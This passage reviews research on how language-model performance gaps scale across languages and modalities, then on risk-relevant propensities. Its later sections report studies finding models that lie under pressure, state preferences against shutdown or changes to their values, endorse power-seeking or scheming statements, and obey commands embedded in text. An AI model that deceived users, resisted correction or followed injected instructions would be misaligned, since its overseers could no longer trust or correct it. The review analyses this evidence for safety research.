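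| Total parameters | Active parameters | English | Mean of the ten others | Gap (points) | Ratio of success rates | Ratio of failure rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 3 billion | 17.8% | 9.7% | 8.1 | 1.83 | 1.10 | 2.0 |
| 122 billion | 10 billion | 19.7% | 12.2% | 7.5 | 1.62 | 1.09 | 1.8 |
| 27 billion | 27 billion | 27.5% | 17.1% | 10.4 | 1.61 | 1.14 | 1.8 |
| 397 billion | 17 billion | 31.6% | 18.8% | 12.7 | 1.68 | 1.19 | 2.0 |

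Caciolai and colleagues conclude that the gap between English and the other languages widens as models grow. The four columns show different measures of this gap for the same eleven sets of test results. From the smallest model to the largest, the gap grows from 8.1 to 12.7 points, and the ratio of failure rates also grows. But the ratio of success rates falls, and the odds ratio (the odds of success in English divided by the odds in the other languages) is about 2 for both models.

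The rows are also sorted by score, from lowest to highest, rather than by model size. Sorted by total parameters, the gaps are 10.4, 8.1, 7.5 and 12.7 points. Sorted by active parameters, they are 8.1, 7.5, 12.7 and 10.4. The gap does not rise steadily in either order, and with four models of two different designs, a trend would be hard to distinguish from chance. The safer conclusion is the one in the paper's abstract, that the gap does not close with scale.

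The mean of ten languages also combines opposite trends. From the smallest to the largest mixture-of-experts model, success in Hindi rises from 3.0% to 9.2%, and the ratio of English success to Hindi success falls from 5.9 to 3.4. Success in Indonesian rises from 14.7% to 21.6%, but English improves faster, and the ratio grows from 1.2 to 1.5. Indonesian falls behind English on every measure in the table. Hindi catches up in ratio and in odds, although its gap in percentage points grows from 14.8 to 22.4.

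Some of the gap comes from translation errors. One scenario asks about events whose titles begin with "Research". In Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, "titles" was translated as a word for job positions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 failed all three attempts in each of those languages, though it passed every attempt in English. An automated diagnosis attributed about 35% of that model's gap to translation defects, 10% to errors by the grading system, and 55% to genuine failures of the model. Human annotators confirmed the diagnosis in 91% of sampled cases.

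Such defects can make the gap in points widen as models improve, even if each model is equally good in every language. Caciolai and colleagues estimate that they make 6.4% of scenario-language pairs unsolvable. If the affected scenarios are of average difficulty, they lower a model's score by 6.4% of what it would otherwise be, which is 1.1 points for the smallest Qwen model and 2.0 for the largest. This effect is too small to explain the whole 4.6-point rise in the gap, but even a perfect model would score about 6 points lower on the translated versions.

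Seven stronger agents, including three commercial ones, all did better in English too. Caciolai and colleagues gave each agent three attempts and counted a scenario as solved if any of them passed. The gap was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro (8.8 points) and Claude Opus 4.7 (9.1), and largest for a small Qwen 3.6 model (18.4). But Claude failed 53% more often in the other languages than in English, compared with 42% for the small Qwen model. Claude's gap also widens to 14.0 points for a single attempt and 17.5 if all three must pass, because it can usually find the solution in another language but does so less consistently.

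### Mathematics with matched problems

An arithmetic problem has the same answer in every language, so it isolates the effect of language better than most tests. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 templates for grade-school word problems in 15 languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Each template produces many versions with different names and numbers, so a model cannot rely on memorised answers. They tested open-weight, instruction-tuned models of various sizes from several families, then fitted one statistical model to all the answers.

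The fit uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Its two main features for languages are resource level, which is the logarithm of a language's page count in Common Crawl, and typological distance, which measures how much a language's grammar differs from that of English. For a model of average size, an increase of one standard deviation in resource level raises the log-odds by 0.77, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. For a model one standard deviation larger, the resource effect falls by 0.27, to 0.50. Larger models therefore narrow the gap between high- and low-resource languages, at least in odds.

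The pattern can differ when scores are measured in percentage points. The table shows scores for two languages that differ by one standard deviation in resources, calculated from the fitted effects of size (1.88), resources and their interaction. Only the starting score of 10% is invented.

| Model size | Lower-resource language | Higher-resource language | Odds ratio | Gap (points) | Ratio of failure rates |
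|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 10% | 24% | 2.8 | 14 | 1.18 |
| Average | 42% | 61% | 2.2 | 19 | 1.49 |
| One standard deviation above average | 83% | 89% | 1.6 | 6 | 1.53 |

The odds ratio falls throughout, the gap in points rises and then falls, and the ratio of failure rates rises throughout. A researcher who tested only the first two sizes and subtracted the scores would conclude that scale favours the better-resourced language. Something close to this happened with the Qwen agents, whose scores are all in the lower part of the range.

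Languages typologically further from English do worse, by 0.25 per standard deviation of distance, and model size has no detectable effect on this penalty (an interaction of 0.02, p = 0.32). If that holds elsewhere, a larger model makes up for scarce text but not for unfamiliar grammar. The effects of grammar and tokenization are hard to separate, though, because distance correlates at 0.8 with the number of tokens a tokenizer needs per word. A language might lag only because its words are split into many tokens.

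The fit's language features account for 92% of the differences between languages in average difficulty, but for only 23% of the variation in how particular models do in particular languages. For example, Apertus-70B, an open model from Switzerland, scored 23% in English where the fit implied 75%. The makeup of the training data is one likely reason for such surprises. Among model families with public data, the average advantage of English over other languages was 7.0 points for EuroLLM, whose pretraining data is half English. It was 41.7 points for OLMo 2 and 25.0 points for OLMo 3, whose data is 90% English. The difference between the two OLMo generations shows that the share of English in the data is not the only factor.

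### When both scores are close to guessing

Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) object in *DEPART* that the usual indices of inequality between languages rate a uniformly weak model the same as a uniformly strong one. A model that only guesses, for example, appears equitable because it scores about the same in every language. The researchers tested seven open-weight models on benchmarks in 63 languages. Across the models, the average score on reasoning tasks rose from 0.38 for the languages with the fewest resources to 0.71 for those with the most. For two of the models, Sarvam-30B and GPT-OSS-20B, scores barely differed between the lower resource tiers, which they attribute to results near the floor.

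In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from local exams and licensing tests, and used GPT-5.5 to translate each into English. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was the best model overall but scored 23% in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia. Gemma 3-4B, a far smaller model, had the top Oromo score at 27%. The ranking of models in Oromo had almost no correlation with the overall ranking (0.007). With scores this close to the floor, the test cannot yet detect whether scale matters in Oromo.

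To study scale, Romanou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers do not depend on the region, such as those in mathematics or physics, and compared each model's answers in the original language with its answers to the English translation. In their regression, again in log-odds, the original language trails English by 0.37 at the average model size. Each further unit of log size narrows the gap by an estimated 0.079, with a credible interval from −0.214 to 0.447. At the low end of that interval, each unit would widen the gap by more than half its average-size value, and at the high end, one unit would eliminate the gap. "No reliable evidence" of narrowing is therefore a fair description, but the study does not show that the gap persists.

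Its averages for individual model families look more hopeful.

| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | English lead, smaller model | English lead, larger model | Odds ratio, smaller | Odds ratio, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 and 27 billion | 9.2 points | 4.0 points | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Qwen 3 | 8 and 32 billion | 9.6 points | 7.3 points | 1.53 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 and 70 billion | 16.3 points | 10.1 points | 1.94 | 1.54 |
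| Aya Expanse | 8 and 32 billion | 16.5 points | 13.0 points | 1.95 | 1.70 |
| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | 9.2 points | 9.2 points | 1.45 | 1.45 |

Four of the five leads shrink in both points and odds. The regression doesn't show this, possibly because it also includes models with as few as 270 million parameters. If those models mostly guess in both languages, they have little gap to close, and they flatten the trend.

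Translation flaws exaggerate English's lead in the agent tasks, but they understate it here because the English version is the translated one. If a fixed share of questions is defective, strong models again lose more points than weak ones, which would make English's lead appear to shrink with scale. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 81.1% on these questions in the original languages and 75.5% in English. The model seems unlikely to understand physics better in the average of 91 languages than in English, so some questions probably lost their meaning in translation.

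Guessing also distorts the comparison between kinds of regional knowledge. Romanou and colleagues separate widely documented facts about a place, such as its major wars, from knowledge recorded mainly in local sources, such as folk customs. Llama 3.1-8B scores 38.4% on the first kind and 29.5% on the second, while the 70-billion-parameter version scores 65.4% and 45.3%, so the gap grows from 8.9 to 20.1 points. The small model's gap is narrow because both of its scores are fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing. After subtracting that 25%, the small model's score on documented facts is about three times its score on local knowledge, but the large model's is only about twice.

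Some knowledge seems to be missing from every model. The 23 models as a group did no better than chance in either language on 13.6% of the questions about particular places, rising to 34% for Ghana and 30% for Nigeria. Harder questions may explain part of that contrast, since the exams differ in subject and difficulty. Romanou and colleagues warn against using the exams to compare countries.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the moral judgments of 13 open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters in six languages. On one dataset, native speakers of each language had supplied the correct answers. English still came first, with a weighted F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.75, against 0.63 for Spanish, 0.47 for Arabic and 0.32 for Hindi. Poor translation cannot explain that order. But a model that always gave the same answer on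 a balanced yes-or-no test would score 0.33. If the Hindi questions are roughly balanced, the models may have given the same answer throughout, and their score would be a poor starting point for measuring how fast performance in Hindi improves.

### What post-training changes

Many recent models have a reasoning mode, learned in post-training, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Enevoldsen and colleagues compared the same models with this mode on and off. Reasoning raised scores overall and reduced the effect of resource level by 0.20 in log-odds, so it helped more in languages with less text. It also helped small models more than large ones. The estimated benefit for typologically distant languages was small and disappeared in some alternative analyses.

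The agent tasks provided no evidence that letting a model reason for longer, as distinct from training it to reason, closes the gap. Caciolai and colleagues reran Claude Opus 4.7 in Italian, Japanese and Turkish at two high effort settings, and in seven of twelve combinations of language and skill it remained significantly worse than in English. The largest Qwen 3.5 model did no better on the benchmark with high effort than with low.

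Some of the errors that post-training could fix have little to do with knowledge. The mathematics test requires the final answer in a marked box, and unreadable answers count as wrong. Models followed this format 94.5% of the time in German and 77.1% in Marathi, so more instruction training in Marathi might raise the score without improving the models' arithmetic. It would not remove the whole gap, because models working in low-resource languages already make more mistakes when they extract the numbers from the problem, and further mistakes accumulate in the steps that follow.

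Building a model for many languages doesn't guarantee a small gap either. In the table above, Aya Expanse, Cohere's multilingual model, has a larger English lead than Qwen 3 at the same 8 billion parameters. But Aya Expanse targets 23 languages and the exam questions cover 91, so the comparison mostly concerns languages it wasn't designed for.

Uppadhyay and colleagues measured how similar a model's internal vectors for sentences in a language are to its vectors for the same sentences in English, a more basic quantity that training might change. This similarity was the strongest predictor of scores in their study. An increase of one standard deviation went with 6.5 more points on knowledge tasks and 9.4 more on reasoning. The finding fits the idea, discussed earlier for subgroups, that one group's data helps another when the model represents the two alike. But this is a correlation, and a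 model might represent a language well simply because it has seen more of it.

Developers' own reports provide limited evidence on performance across languages. Caciolai and colleagues note that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking gives no multilingual results, and that when developers of frontier agents test other languages, they mostly use single questions about factual knowledge. Strong models lose the least performance in other languages on such questions.

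### Speech and images

Speech recognition offers a cleaner test of size because researchers have trained a controlled series of models. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained the *OWLS* models, which have 0.25 to 18 billion parameters, on up to 360,000 hours of speech in 150 languages. They found that larger models recognized low-resource languages and dialects better, and they present scale as a way to reduce bias. Whether the gap between languages closes still depends on the measure, because when two error rates fall by the same proportion, the difference between them shrinks but their ratio stays the same.

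Adding image data seems to help models more with less familiar cultures than with Western ones. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 100 billion pairs of images and text. At that scale, performance had nearly stopped improving on common Western-centric benchmarks but was still improving on tests of cultural diversity and in low-resource languages. Rare objects and customs may appear often enough for a model to learn them only in a very large collection. Filtering the data for quality, which developers usually do to save compute, reduced the range of cultures it represented. These results contrast with the parallel lines that Held and colleagues found when they gave a small model more English text, perhaps because that model was too small to learn rare material.

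In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested nearly 100 vision models on photographs of household objects from around the world. Accuracy differed between regions by 7 to 20 points, and the gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. Part of that growth would be expected on any test where the weakest models recognise little from any region. The models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison reflects a decade of progress more than the effect of scale alone. Retraining only a model's last layer on more representative pictures cut the gap by over two thirds.

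## Risk-relevant behaviours

The gaps described so far concern what a model can do, such as predict Nigerian English or solve a problem in Hindi, but much of the worry about advanced AI concerns what a model tends to do. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) calls the first a capability and the second a propensity, a tendency to act in a certain way under specific conditions. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) argues that a highly capable system is less worrying if it has no inclination to harm people. Even a reliable forecast of growing cyber capability therefore covers only part of the risk.

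Pretraining only rewards a model for predicting what people write. It sets no target for how often the model should agree that it wants more power, and better prediction can make an unwanted behaviour more common. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) gives toxic language as an example, citing an evaluation in which the largest GPT-3 models produced the most toxic text. The internet contains a lot of toxic text, and larger models imitate the internet better.

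A gap between two propensities also means something different from a gap between two losses. When the loss on law questions approaches the loss on physics questions, the model has caught up in law. But a model that becomes as likely to endorse deception as to say it wants more computing power hasn't caught up in anything, and the change could be good or bad depending on which probability moved.

### Five clusters of statements

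For their third case study, Held and colleagues used questions from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. Language models wrote the questions, and each one tests for a narrow tendency, such as a desire for popularity. Held and colleagues describe the collection as 154 datasets, and their published mapping sorts 28 behaviours into five clusters.

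| Cluster | Behaviours | Example | Trend with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement (the baseline) | 6 | Wanting to be trained with more compute | Rises |
| Influence | 8 | Wanting to acquire wealth | Rises |
| Self-replication | 3 | Wanting to build other AIs with the same goals | Rises |
| Scheming | 6 | Being willing to deceive users in order to help them | Roughly flat |
| Incorrigibility | 5 | Not wanting to be shut down | Flat or falls |

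The score for a cluster is the average probability that a model gives to the answers that match the risky behaviour. When there are two permitted answers, a model that gives them equal probability scores 50%. The next table gives the slopes for the last two clusters, in percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Training text | Scheming | Incorrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 0.00 | −0.03 |
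| DCLM Baseline | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Nemotron-CC | +0.02 | −0.39 |

Held and colleagues conclude that scale makes risks tied to capability and influence more likely by default, while "adversarial" risks do not appear to emerge in pretraining. They suggest that developers could use these trends to decide which risks to reduce first.

The clusters do not separate these two kinds of risk cleanly. Wanting to acquire power is in the influence cluster, while wanting to acquire it discreetly is in the scheming cluster. The self-improvement cluster includes wanting to grow more intelligent against the wishes of one's creators, which is adversarial in the ordinary sense. Grouping the behaviours reduces noise, but fitting a separate slope to each would show whether that last behaviour rises with the rest of its cluster or stays flat like the scheming statements.

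### Answers close to 50%

All the scores lie between about 49% and 53%. The steepest decline, for incorrigibility on Nemotron-CC, is less than 0.8 points over the whole range of the suite. Such a small change can be statistically reliable if it is averaged over thousands of questions, but the models still barely favour either answer on average. An average of 51% could also result from strong preferences that cancel out, if the models confidently endorse some statements and reject others.

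One possible cause of small shifts is a general tendency to answer "yes". Suppose a model says "yes" with probability y whatever the question, and "yes" is the risky answer to a share q of the questions in a cluster. Its score is then

qy + (1 − q)(1 − y)

If q is one half, the score is always 50%. If q is 0.6, raising y from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the score from 50% to 52%, and if q is 0.4, the same change lowers it to 48%. A single habit could therefore raise the score in one cluster and lower it in another, even if the meaning of the statements had no effect on the model's answers. Held and colleagues do not report the balance of answers in each cluster. This explanation would be easy to check, because it fails if the balance is even in every cluster.

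The choice of baseline can also mislead. The baseline here, self-improvement, rises with compute, so a cluster that stays constant falls relative to it. If the baseline goes from 50% to 52% while scheming remains at 50%, the relative score for scheming drops by almost 4%. On CommonPile, the absolute slope for scheming is zero, so the whole relative decline comes from the rising baseline. Held and colleagues report both measures, but a reader who saw only the relative plot could conclude that larger models endorse scheming less often.

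The relative trends are fitted with the same power law as the losses, although a probability cannot exceed 100%. The limit hardly matters here, because a power law that rises from 50% to 52% over two tenfold increases in compute would need another 33 tenfold increases to reach 100%. The formula would cause more trouble with rare behaviours. If the probability of a harmful action doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the probability of the safe alternative falls by only about a thousandth of its value. The relative trend would then depend heavily on which of the two answers a researcher chose to score. Log-odds avoid this problem because swapping the answers changes only the sign.

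It is harder to know what a small base model's answers reveal about its behaviour. When it answers "yes", it is only predicting what would follow the question in a document. The first three clusters could rise simply because people often write approvingly of intelligence, popularity and wealth. A model may also endorse acquiring wealth but never try to acquire any, or reject deception but still deceive.

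Scheming may require abilities that the models in the suite lack. In 2023, McKenzie and colleagues knew of no examples of deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to pursue the intended goal during training but pursues another one elsewhere. They thought this was partly because models could not yet tell when someone was monitoring their outputs. Ren and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which more capable models acted deceptively in pursuit of their goals. A flat line up to 10^20 FLOPs is therefore poor evidence that scheming will stay flat beyond that. The case study supports only the claim that, among small base models, average agreement rises slightly for some kinds of statement and not for others.

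### Trends that reversed

The Inverse Scaling Prize shows how risky it is to extrapolate a behavioural trend. McKenzie and colleagues ran this public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and offered up to $100,000 for the most important example. They received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes but no first or second prize, mainly because the winning tasks did not sufficiently demonstrate real-world consequences. They tested the tasks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs.

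They proposed four causes for the declines. Larger models may follow memorised text instead of the prompt, imitate common human errors, solve an easier task that resembles the intended one, or pick up a misleading pattern from correct examples. Most of the tasks measure accuracy, but several involve behaviour that matters for safety, such as whether a model follows its instructions. The table shows two tasks for the first cause and one for each of the others.

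| Task | What the model has to do | Trend in the contest | Later or larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | Mostly falls throughout | GPT-4 still below chance |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument that people often get wrong | Falls from near 100% to near 0% | GPT-4 near 100% |
| NeQA | Answer questions that contain "not" | Falls below chance after about 10^22 FLOPs | Slight upturn in PaLM |
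| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Falls below chance at about 10^22 FLOPs | GPT-4 at 100% |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence without obeying a command in it | Improves until about 10^21 FLOPs, then worsens | Worst in large models trained to follow instructions |

On the last three tasks, performance starts to decline beyond the largest budget in the 255-model suite. An experiment that stopped at 10^20 FLOPs would have shown nothing unusual on the first two and steady improvement on the third, Prompt Injection. On that task, small models could not copy the text at all, somewhat larger ones learned to copy it, and still larger ones also learned to follow the embedded command, which is the harmful tendency.

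Modus Tollens also shows the problem with unbalanced answers. The correct answer to every question is "yes", so a model that switches from usually saying "yes" to usually saying "no" goes from mostly right to mostly wrong. McKenzie and colleagues think this probably explains why most scores are near 100% or 0%.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the eleven tasks fell and then rose again in larger models. McKenzie and colleagues count seven such tasks but note that the larger versions of PaLM, a Google model, still did worse than the small ones on three of the tasks. When the prompt included a single worked example, performance became flat or U-shaped on every task where it had steadily declined.

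The same happened with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. Larger models at first repeated the misconceptions more often, but Ren and colleagues report that still larger models have reversed this trend. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) nevertheless cites the early TruthfulQA results, along with rising social bias on a test called BBQ, as signs that misalignment persists and may grow with scale. The reversal makes the TruthfulQA results weaker evidence, at least for the prediction that misalignment may grow.

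An older result from programming has the form of a relative scaling law. As McKenzie and colleagues recount, Chen and colleagues tested models of different sizes on code prompts with and without subtle bugs. Larger models wrote more correct code after both kinds of prompt, but the gap between the two widened with model size, so the quality of the user's code affected larger models more. One possible explanation is that a model trained to continue code learns to follow bugs with more bugs.

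Newer models still show declines with size on some problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems on which larger models do worse, which make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. The pattern appears within the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. The average effect is very large partly because it covers only problems that show a decline. The effect is on accuracy, so it does not show that larger models have worse intentions.

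### Honesty and accuracy

TruthfulQA measures whether answers are true, which depends on knowledge as well as honesty. Ren and colleagues built MASK to measure honesty and accuracy separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The evaluator asks about the fact several times in neutral terms and treats a consistent answer as the model's belief. A separate prompt puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing publicity for an organisation with something to hide. If the model's response contradicts that belief, it counts as a lie. The evaluator measures accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth.

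Across 27 models from five families, those trained with more compute tended to score higher on accuracy (rank correlation 0.87) and lower on honesty (−0.60), meaning that by this measure they lied more often. In one comparison of ten models, lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These models are from early 2025 or before, so the rates are out of date.

Part of the negative correlation could come from the definition of honesty, which is 1 minus the share of examples with a lie. Evasive answers do not count as lies under this definition, and a model without a consistent belief cannot lie, so ignorance improves its score. Suppose two models both lie in half of the cases in which they have a belief. If the weaker one has a belief in 60% of the examples and the stronger one in 90%, they lie in 30% and 45% of all examples, so their honesty scores are 70% and 55%.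 The stronger model seems less honest although both respond to pressure in the same way. Testing whether honesty itself declines would require comparing models only on facts that they all know.

The automated scoring adds some uncertainty, since it agreed with manual labels on 86.4% of 150 sampled examples. Even so, the results contradict the idea that honesty improves automatically as models learn more. No model shown in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of the examples.

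*Safetywashing* (2024), an earlier paper led by Ren, offers a more general way to check such claims by correlating many models' scores on each safety benchmark with a measure of their general capability. If the correlation is high, the benchmark mostly rewards capability, and a developer who presents a better score as progress in safety may only have built a more capable model. The MASK results illustrate the idea with training compute in place of general capability, since accuracy follows compute closely but honesty does not.

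The check has limits. A benchmark can correlate with capability and still measure something people care about, such as factual accuracy. A low correlation may only mean the benchmark is noisy, since a test scored by coin flips would also have a correlation near zero. A high correlation does not determine the size of a performance gap, as with the general factor in benchmark scores.

### Preferences that become more consistent

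Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders. From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that represents how strongly the model favours it. Each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

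P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by as much as the square root in the denominator, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better these utilities predict the model's other choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

Among 23 models, larger ones had more definite preferences and contradicted themselves less. For the largest, the chance that preferences among three random outcomes formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, but z over x) was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as evidence that value systems emerge with scale.

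Some of the trend would appear even if scale improved only comprehension. A model that chooses at random produces a cycle for a quarter of triples, because two of the eight combinations of answers are cyclic. A model that always picks the first option looks indifferent when each pair is shown in both orders. As a model learns to read the question and apply the same standard each time, cycles disappear and its preferences become more definite. Coherence is therefore partly a capability, and an increase in it is not evidence that the preferences have become better or worse.

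Mazeika and colleagues find that larger models are less willing to accept changes to their own future values, and describe this as a decline in corrigibility. The experiment measures only the preferences that models state when asked, so it provides no evidence that they would actively resist retraining. The finding still seems to conflict with the flat or falling incorrigibility that Held and colleagues report.

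| Study | Models | Measure | Trend with scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held and colleagues | Small base models with one training recipe | Agreement with statements against shutdown and oversight | Flat or falling |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Published models of various sizes | Stated preference against changes to their values | Rising |
| Ren and colleagues | Published models from five families | False statements under pressure | Rising |

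Post-training is the most obvious explanation for the difference, and there is good evidence that it can change both a propensity and how it changes with model size. McKenzie and colleagues report that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, reversed the tendency of larger models to repeat misconceptions. They also cite Perez and colleagues, who found that the same kind of training introduced political biases, including a preference for liberal answers, that grew with model size. In the contest, two series of models with post-training declined more steeply than base models on a task of copying a sentence with its mistakes.

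On MASK, DeepSeek-V3 lied in 53.5% of examples and DeepSeek-R1 in 42.9%, although both come from the same pretrained base model. Ren and colleagues attribute differences in honesty largely to fine-tuning and other design decisions. Mazeika and colleagues show that further training can move a model's preferences towards those of a citizen assembly, which reduced its political bias in new situations as well.

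This evidence does not establish that post-training explains the conflict in the table, because the studies also differ in model size, question wording and what they count as a risky answer. Mazeika and colleagues and Ren and colleagues compare finished models, in which compute and post-training change together. A direct test would give several sizes of one base model the same post-training and ask them the same questions before and after. The models that Held and colleagues released would suit this test if they are large enough to understand the questions.

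### Unequal protection

Post-training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but this can protect some people or groups better than others. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 43,961 prompts meant to elicit hateful text about one of 16 groups. Their defence rate is the share of prompts on which a model withholds the harmful content. They measure disparity as the standard deviation of the defence rates across groups.

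Disparity rose with model size in all three open-weight families tested: Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The table shows some of the results in English. The last column divides the disparity by the average defence rate.

| Model | Average defence rate | Disparity (points) | Disparity ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 2% | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 16% | 6.2 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% | about 9.5 | 0.40 |
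| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 5.9 | 0.16 |

Some growth in disparity was inevitable because the smallest Qwen model starts so close to the floor. But disparity also grew relative to the models' average, and the spread in log-odds roughly doubled. Sampling error makes the contrast between the models look smaller than it is. With about 2,000 prompts for each group, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 0.3 points in the smaller model, most of the 0.4 observed. In the larger model, chance would account for only 0.8 of the 6.2 points.

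The largest Qwen model refused 31% of the prompts about Black people, but only 7% and 8% of those about people with mental and physical disabilities. The smallest model's rates were all close to 2%, so refusals increased with scale for all three groups, but much more for prompts about Black people. Brito and colleagues overstate the case when they describe protection for people with disabilities as stagnant.

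Llama-3.2-1B is the main exception. It had a higher defence rate than the largest Qwen and Gemma models, and its disparity was small relative to that rate, though in percentage points it was almost the same as Qwen-3 32B's. This shows that a small model can have a low relative disparity without being uniformly vulnerable. Disparity still rises with size within the Llama family, but that family mixes three releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), so its models differ in more than size.

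The prompts for each group were based on different hateful texts, and some groups' texts may have been easier to recognise as harmful. This could explain part of the gap between groups at any one model size, and perhaps some of the gap's growth if larger models respond more to explicit hostility. A related pattern in Portuguese, with a smaller spread, makes it less likely that the result is an accident of the English texts. The result differs from the covert dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found, because the prompts here name the group openly.

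Brito and colleagues then gave Llama-3.2-1B additional training on pairs of good and bad responses, leaving out every prompt about Native Americans. Its defence rate on those prompts rose from 32% to 73%, so protection learned for some groups carried over to another. They trained only this size. Their test contains no harmless prompts, so some of the improvement, like some of the model's original advantage, could come from refusing too much.
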